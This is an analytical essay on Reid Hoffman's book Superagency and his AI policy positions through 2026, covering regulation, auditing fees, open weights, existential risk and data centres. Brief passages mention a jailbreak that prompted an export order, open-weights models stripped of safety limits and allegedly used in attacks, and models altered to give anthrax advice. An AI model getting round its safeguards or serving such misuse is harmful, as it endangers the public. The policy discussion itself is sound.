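Rules can also make people freer. A law that everyone must drive on the right takes a choice away from each driver, but without it nobody could drive fast. According to SoBrief's account of this chapter, the freedom to innovate and the obligation to regulate both matter. In a passage quoted in KQED's *In “SuperAgency,” Reid Hoffman Argues AI Will Empower, not Diminish, Us*, the book promises that AI will give people "cognitive mobility" as cars gave them physical mobility. Hoffman had made a similar point about self-driving cars in an earlier essay, *Driving in the Networked Age*. He argued that they could safely travel at 90 miles an hour with little space between their bumpers, while human drivers doing the same would crash constantly. A freeway might then carry six or eight times as much traffic.

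This may be the best argument for regulation in the book, but it covers two kinds of rule. Once most people drive on the right, everyone has a strong reason to do the same, so the rule needs little enforcement. A speed limit is different because each driver can save a few minutes by speeding while others bear part of the risk. Voluntary commitments can work for the first kind of rule but are likely to fail for the second. A common format for labelling AI-generated images is probably more like driving on the right, at least for companies that want their labels to work everywhere. Spending an extra three months on safety tests while a competitor releases its model is like keeping to the speed limit.

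### "The United States of A(I)merica"

The chapter on the United States uses the difficulty of coordination as an argument for speed. According to Shortform's summary, the main fear expressed in the book is that democracies will withdraw from AI development and leave it to less benevolent powers. PrometheusRoot says that Hoffman wants the country to give AI the kind of priority it gave the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme, to stay ahead of China. The book appeared just as the Chinese company DeepSeek was alarming American investors with a capable model that it said had cost little to train. Goldman (2025), in *Reid Hoffman’s new book touts humanity’s ‘superagency’ over AI*, reported Hoffman's view that DeepSeek proved why the US must stay ahead.

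The argument is strong against a long pause by one country. If American developers are six months ahead and stop for a year while their rivals continue, they end up six months behind. The argument is much weaker against modest rules, because a reporting requirement that delays American developers by two weeks still leaves them more than five months ahead.

DeepSeek's success is also awkward for Hoffman. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company almost certainly had some kind of access to larger models and could not have done the work without it. If those models were American, American developers had helped a rival catch up, and releasing models faster could shorten their lead.

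### Harms that are slow, hidden or permanent

Learning from use works best when people can see the harm, each failure is small, and someone can fix the problem. Cars mostly met these conditions. A crash is obvious at once and hurts a few people, and engineers can improve the next model.

Social media fit much less well. Carr (2025) argues in *Who can save us from social media?* that the platforms took hold before people could spot their darker effects, and that it may now be too late to regulate them. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, and Instagram started in 2010. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Olivier Sylvain Wants to Reclaim the Internet from Big Tech* that juries in New Mexico and California found Meta and Google liable in March 2026 for harms to young users. Researchers still disagree about how much social media damages teenagers' mental health, and two verdicts won't settle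 it. That disagreement is part of the problem Carr describes, because a government that waits for clear evidence of a harm that builds up slowly and has many possible causes may wait twenty years.

*Is AI expanding human agency or outsourcing it?*, a review in People Matters, criticizes the book for avoiding any meaningful discussion of this record. Hoffman's interviewer raised a version of this objection, asking him whether iterative deployment would deal with harms that individual users can't see. Hoffman answered that people who worry about losing their agency to AI try ChatGPT and don't experience that loss, and that if very few people do, this counts against the worry. That doesn't answer the question, because users can't report harms they haven't noticed. A teenager who sleeps slightly worse each month, for example, may not connect it with an app.

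Hoffman gave a better answer later in the same interview, when he said people should state their concern as something they can measure, start measuring it, and consider acting if the number rises alarmingly. With social media, this would have meant tracking teenagers' sleep and depression from the start and comparing them with the platforms' own data on use. That might well have worked, but only if someone had thought of the right measurements early and could make the companies hand over the data. By September 2026 Hoffman himself was citing social media's effect on children's mental health as a real harm that Americans had experienced from new technology.

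AI companies may correct some harms much faster than social media companies have, though in one case it took a death and a lawsuit. People Matters cites Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long exchanges with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the company introduced parental controls the next month.

Correcting mistakes quickly doesn't help when nobody can undo the harm. Andrew Maynard, a professor at Arizona State University, reverses the book's subtitle in Future of Being Human's *AI and the lure of permissionless innovation*, asking what could go wrong as people prise "the guardrails of responsibility" off AI. Mark van Rijmenam, who recommends the essay in The Digital Speaker's *AI Without a Safety Net*, argues that "fix later" is flawed because some mistakes may be irreversible. His example is bias in automated decisions, but a company can often correct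 that, at least for future applicants. Open weights are a better example, because once a developer has published a model's parameters, people keep copies that the developer can't recall.

Learning from use also depends on the size of the first failure. A developer whose medical app harms fifty patients can fix the fault before the next million conversations, but if someone starts a pandemic with a model's help, the developer learns about the fault only after the disease has killed people who never used the model.

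Neither Hoffman nor Beato is known to have replied to Maynard, but Hoffman partly answers him by making an exception for extreme dangers. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that developers should be cautious about releasing open weights, because people could alter a model until it gave advice on making and delivering anthrax. This accepts the objection for the worst cases, but it is in tension with the first step of his argument, that people predict badly. To decide which models belong in the exception, someone has to predict what people could do with them. He can probably hold both views, since testing whether a model gives useful advice about anthrax is much easier than forecasting its effect on employment, though someone has to run that test before the model is released.

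## 2025 and 2026: audits, penalties and a changing view of extreme risk

At the Council on Foreign Relations on January 30, 2025, the interviewer asked Hoffman what rules he would choose if he were in charge of AI. According to the transcript, he would start with the worst cases, seeking early protection against rogue states, terrorists and criminals, who might, for example, take down the electricity grid. For most other problems, he would have governments say which harm they want to prevent, measure it, and let companies find ways to reduce it.

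### Fees that rise with the harm

Hoffman gave the example of footage of terrorist attacks on social media. He said regulators tend to prescribe a method, such as a fifteen-minute delay. He would instead have the platform's own auditors count how many people saw the footage. The platform would pay little for one viewer, because one viewing hardly affects society, but more at 10,000 viewers and more again at 100,000.

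He gave no amounts, so the fees in this example are invented. Suppose a platform owes nothing for a clip that one person sees, $100,000 once 10,000 people have seen it, and $2 million once 100,000 have. If five clips a year reach 100,000 people, the platform owes $10 million. A $3 million filter that stopped four of them almost at once would save it $8 million in fees, so it would probably buy the filter. A rule requiring a fifteen-minute delay wouldn't give it the same incentive, because it would comply just by installing the delay, however many people saw the footage afterwards. The delay would also hold up everyone's live streams, including those of birthday parties.

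Because the penalty rises in steps, the platform owes the same $100,000 whether it removes a clip after 11,000 views or 99,000. A fee for each extra viewer would fix that. The auditors are a bigger problem. Hoffman took the idea from corporate governance, where auditors check a company's accounts for the public, and he thought AI audits could stay private if government inquiries had access to them. But the company would choose and pay the auditor, and an auditor who counted 99,000 viewers instead of 101,000 would save the client $1.9 million. Financial auditing has had the same problem. Enron's auditor approved accounts that hid large debts, and after the company collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. Hoffman's scheme probably needs similar oversight.

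Views are easy to count but only a rough measure of harm. A clip that horrifies 100,000 people may do less damage than one a single viewer studies and imitates. Some effects of AI are much harder to measure. If a chatbot made its users slightly worse at judging evidence, no auditor could tell from the company's records, because they don't show how those people would have reasoned without it. An experiment that kept some people off the chatbot for a year might give an estimate, but by then the company would have replaced the model.

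The scheme also fails when a company can't pay. A start-up with $20 million might release a model with a one in 1,000 chance of enabling an attack that does $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but the start-up can lose only its $20 million, so its own expected loss is $20,000 and a $50,000 safety measure isn't worth buying. A larger fine wouldn't change that. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer would want to inspect the model first, but few insurers would cover $100 billion.

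This is a good argument for treating extreme risks separately, as Hoffman does, but he was vague about what this would involve. He wanted companies to have safety and security plans, and to be able to tell officials which bad cases they were testing for and what they had learned. He also said that making developers get a series of approvals from a regulator doesn't work for most software. The word "most" allows for an exception, but he did not say who could stop a release if a company's answers were poor.

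### Open weights

Hoffman is cautious about open weights, although he told the audience that he was a "massive open source advocate" and had spent eleven years on the board of Mozilla, which makes the open-source Firefox browser. Anyone can read the code of ordinary open-source software and find its faults. He argued that publishing a model's weights does not bring this benefit, because people can use the model but have little ability to analyse it.

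That claim is too strong, since outside researchers do study open models in ways they can't study closed ones. But they can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, so his caution doesn't depend on the claim.

Hoffman supported some forms of openness. Ten days after the event, Kahn (2025) reported in *LinkedIn cofounder Reid Hoffman, Hugging Face CEO Clement Delangue sign open letter* that Hoffman had joined a call for public data sets and incentives to develop small AI models. Small models are usually less dangerous, so his two positions are fairly consistent for now. But size may not remain a useful dividing line, since Hoffman expected the developers of large models to help produce many effective small ones. Testing what a model can do would be more reliable than measuring its size.

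Open weights also complicate Hoffman's preference for focusing on particular applications of AI rather than the underlying technology. He expressed this preference when the investor Esther Dyson asked him about predatory business models. If someone used AI to get more people to smoke, he said, the answer might be a ban or a warning label. Such rules work for a company selling a product, but they have little effect on someone who downloads a model and builds their own application to plan an attack.

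### The European Union as referee

Hoffman again compared Europe to a referee, as he had at Wharton. He thought European lawmakers had in effect told companies, through the GDPR privacy law, not to build this kind of technology there. He expected European leaders to keep setting up committees to decide what to allow, and said it would be hard to harmonise rules with them until they accepted that innovation means some things will go wrong.

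Europe has few leading AI companies, but the GDPR can't be the whole explanation. The French developer Mistral started in 2023, five years after the law took effect, and European start-ups also have less capital. The metaphor is also weak because a referee isn't trying to win, and a government that protects its citizens from a dangerous product has succeeded even if the product comes from abroad. Hoffman's scheme needs a referee too, because somebody has to define the harm, set the fees and check the auditors.

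### The quarrel with David Sacks

In October 2025 Hoffman argued in public with David Sacks, the White House adviser who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. Hoffman defended Anthropic and wrote that some other labs clearly disregarded safety, mentioning "bots that sometimes go full-fascist". He did not name those labs, but Nolan points out that Elon Musk's company xAI was not on his list of careful developers. Sacks called Hoffman the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump, and Musk endorsed Sacks. Hoffman replied that he was available when Sacks was ready for a professional conversation.

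Neither man discussed the merits in much detail. The charge of regulatory capture doesn't fit SB 53, the California law that Anthropic supported, very well. The law requires transparency from leading labs, so its costs fall mainly on companies like Anthropic rather than on newcomers.

Sacks's better argument was that different laws in each state would create a "patchwork" and slow American companies in a race with China. Hoffman believes in that race too, but a patchwork is a reason for Congress to write one national law. The administration had backed a bill to block states from regulating AI for a decade. Blocking state laws without replacing them would remove the patchwork but leave no rules.

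### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the government used an export control order to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos. Hoffman's exception for extreme risks seems to call for this kind of power. Lichtenberg reports that a warning from Amazon's chief executive prompted the order. The warning was about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, which Anthropic was already trying to fix.

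Hoffman told Masters of Scale that the order was "mixed news" and broadly bad, and he saw no principle behind it. He welcomed officials' attention to threats such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and said they should intervene when they need to.

His objection is reasonable, but his own January 2025 outline had the same fault. It named the dangers that justify early action but not who would test for them, how much danger was too much, or how a company could appeal. An official could have cited it to support the order. The government could instead keep any model that scored above a stated level on a government hacking test off the market until the developer fixed the problem. That rule would come closer to what he wants because it would apply to every developer.

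### Existential risk in 2025 and 2026

Hoffman talked about human extinction quite differently in early 2025 and in September 2026. Fortune (2025) reports that he compares a risk with that of driving to the airport, and doesn't worry much if the chance is about the same. If the risk is existential, he said, that is part of the reason to put more energy into steering carefully.

The second half of that answer matters because even an extinction risk as small as the risk of killing someone on a 20-mile drive could justify a lot of spending on safety. At the 2023 rate of 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, the risk from that drive is roughly one in four million. The same chance of killing everyone on Earth would amount to about 2,000 deaths on average, even without counting future generations.

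At the time he treated the danger as fairly remote. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that it was "not at all clear" that anyone would build a superintelligence, and that he worried most about a difficult transition. In Quartz's *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman on our AI future*, an interview from the early months of Trump's second term, he described one kind of doomer as believing in an existential risk "like the Terminator robot scenario".

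Hoffman takes a different tone in his essay of September 16, 2026, calling the risk both real and "genuinely complicated". He mentions researchers who resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic because they feared their employers were mismanaging the risk, and says that people who build AI can't issue such warnings and then expect the public to welcome AI "on faith".

He also praises a response from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who four days earlier had called for slower advances in the most powerful models, independent evaluators inside the labs, and coordinated government safety requirements. Hoffman calls this a serious attempt to reconcile technological leadership with safety, and welcomes the fact that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agrees that pacing and independent evaluators are needed. Evaluators who don't answer to the developer are a stricter check than the company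 auditors Hoffman proposed in 2025, so his view of the remedy seems to have changed along with his view of the risk. He doesn't say whether evaluators should be able to block a release.

Hoffman still rejects a moratorium. He thinks it would require unrealistic global cooperation, and that if only well-intentioned developers stopped, power would pass to less accountable actors, including hostile countries such as China. The same objection applies less strongly to slowing down, and he doesn't say how much delay he would accept.

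The essay also criticises accelerationists at the other extreme, who believe that "speed is safety" and that any friction is intolerable. This is awkward for Hoffman, who had called a chapter of *Superagency* "Innovation Is Safety" twenty months earlier, although the book accepted some regulation and the accelerationists he describes accept almost none. But he now says that going faster doesn't by itself protect the people who suffer the consequences.

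### Who gets the benefits

Hoffman mainly criticizes Amodei's plan for not explaining how ordinary Americans would gain. Marc Rotenberg, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had asked Hoffman much the same question in January 2025. He cited the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that innovation tends to concentrate wealth and power unless political institutions prevent it, and asked which institutions Hoffman would set up.

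Hoffman replied that concentrated wealth was older than industry, and that Apple's chief executive and an Uber driver use the same iPhone. He then suggested partnerships between government and business, with audits. The iPhone example shows that a product can reach nearly everyone, but the driver has no say over what Apple charges or which apps it allows. Audits can reveal whether a company keeps its promises, but they don't give anyone else a share of its profits or power.

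In June 2026 Hoffman said on Masters of Scale that he liked the idea of a national investment fund for AI. He objected to taking shares from companies without payment, and suggested that the government buy them at the latest market price, preferably without compulsion. Buying at that price would be fair to investors, including Hoffman, but it would spread less money than it might seem to. If the government bought $10 billion of shares and their value doubled, the gain would be about $30 per American.

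The September essay sets out a "dual mandate" of prosperity for the many and American leadership in AI, while keeping people safe. Hoffman thinks the choices made in the next 36 months will be crucial. He argues that if companies and governments can negotiate when AI is safe enough to advance, they can also negotiate what the public gets from it. In an interview with the Washington Post, he suggested free AI assistants for health, education and legal questions, according to a summary by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, *Сооснователь LinkedIn призвал власти сосредоточиться на пользе ИИ* (2026).

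His most detailed proposal is about data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Hoffman says people are right to reject a company that asks for a thirty-year tax break and a non-disclosure agreement and leaves electricity customers to pay for new power lines. He also thinks that refusing to negotiate gives up tax revenue and jobs, and may send the data centre abroad. He wants nearby communities to decide whether to accept a data centre, and local governments to bargain in public. ПРАЙМ lists the terms he wants in binding agreements: lower electricity bills, job guarantees, spending on roads and other infrastructure, tax relief, and protection from noise and from air and water pollution.

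This is a clear change from his earlier statements. In Masters of Scale's *AI's new tune, Davos & the need for CEO courage*, he called Senator Bernie Sanders's opposition to data centres "stupid thinking" that would hand the economic benefits to Canada. In April 2026, in Semafor's *Reid Hoffman says AI is going to be blamed*, he said that rising electricity costs had "no correlation" with data centres. Five months later he criticised accelerationists for denying the connection, and wrote that data centres had pushed costs up by 20% in places like New Jersey. Both statements could be true if the effect is local and doesn't show up in national figures, but he didn't make that distinction in April.

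Local control gives a vote to the people who will hear a data centre's noise, but many of the people who pay for the electricity live elsewhere. Suppose a data centre adds $2 a month to the bills of a million households across a region, or $24 million a year. The host town has 10,000 households and collects $10 million a year in tax. Its residents pay only $240,000 of the extra cost, so the town gains by agreeing while the region loses. A company can also make several towns compete until one accepts a poor deal. State rules could set minimum terms and make the company pay for the power lines it needs, and towns could still bargain for more.

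### The "cyber hurricane"

At a Fortune event on December 7, 2026, Hoffman predicted that 2027 would be "a cyber hurricane" and said it had already begun. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Reid Hoffman predicts a ‘cyber hurricane’ next year*, reports that when asked about encryption, Hoffman put the chance of having to rewrite the internet at "above 0%". He said encryption algorithms would need regular upgrades and that the encryption built into chips would take longest to fix.

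He pointed to attacks in October that heated supermarket refrigerators across France. He thought Iran was probably responsible and had used open-weights models stripped of their safety limits, but he said he had no inside information. France blames a cyber unit tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Iran denies it. If he is right about the models, this is the kind of misuse he warned about in 2025, but his guess is weak evidence for restricting open weights.

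His remedy was to put more computing power and work into defence. He did not want to slow AI development, arguing that doing so doesn't make anyone better at predicting the future. That is hard to reconcile with his praise in September for Amodei's call to slow the most powerful models. He may distinguish a general slowdown from careful pacing at the frontier, but he doesn't do so in his reported remarks. Much of the case for pacing is also that it gives people time to test models and repair weaknesses, which his argument doesn't address. If replacing vulnerable chips takes three years, a six-month delay is useful even if it doesn't improve anyone's predictions.

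Testing can also reveal a danger before anyone has been hurt, without any forecasting. Suppose an independent evaluator has a new model attack a simulated company network that no earlier model could break into, and it gets in on every attempt. That would show a large jump in a dangerous ability, although if nobody was defending the network, it wouldn't show that the model could break into a well-defended company. Delaying the release would give people time to respond.

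Suppose also that each attempt costs $200, so $1 million would pay for 5,000. A price that low would partly support Hoffman, because a hospital could spend the same money searching its own network for weaknesses. But the hospital would then have to repair them without shutting down its wards, while an attacker needs only one hospital that hasn't finished. More computing power speeds up the search much more than the repairs. Giving defenders a new model sixty days before its general release would help with both, though everyone else would have to wait.
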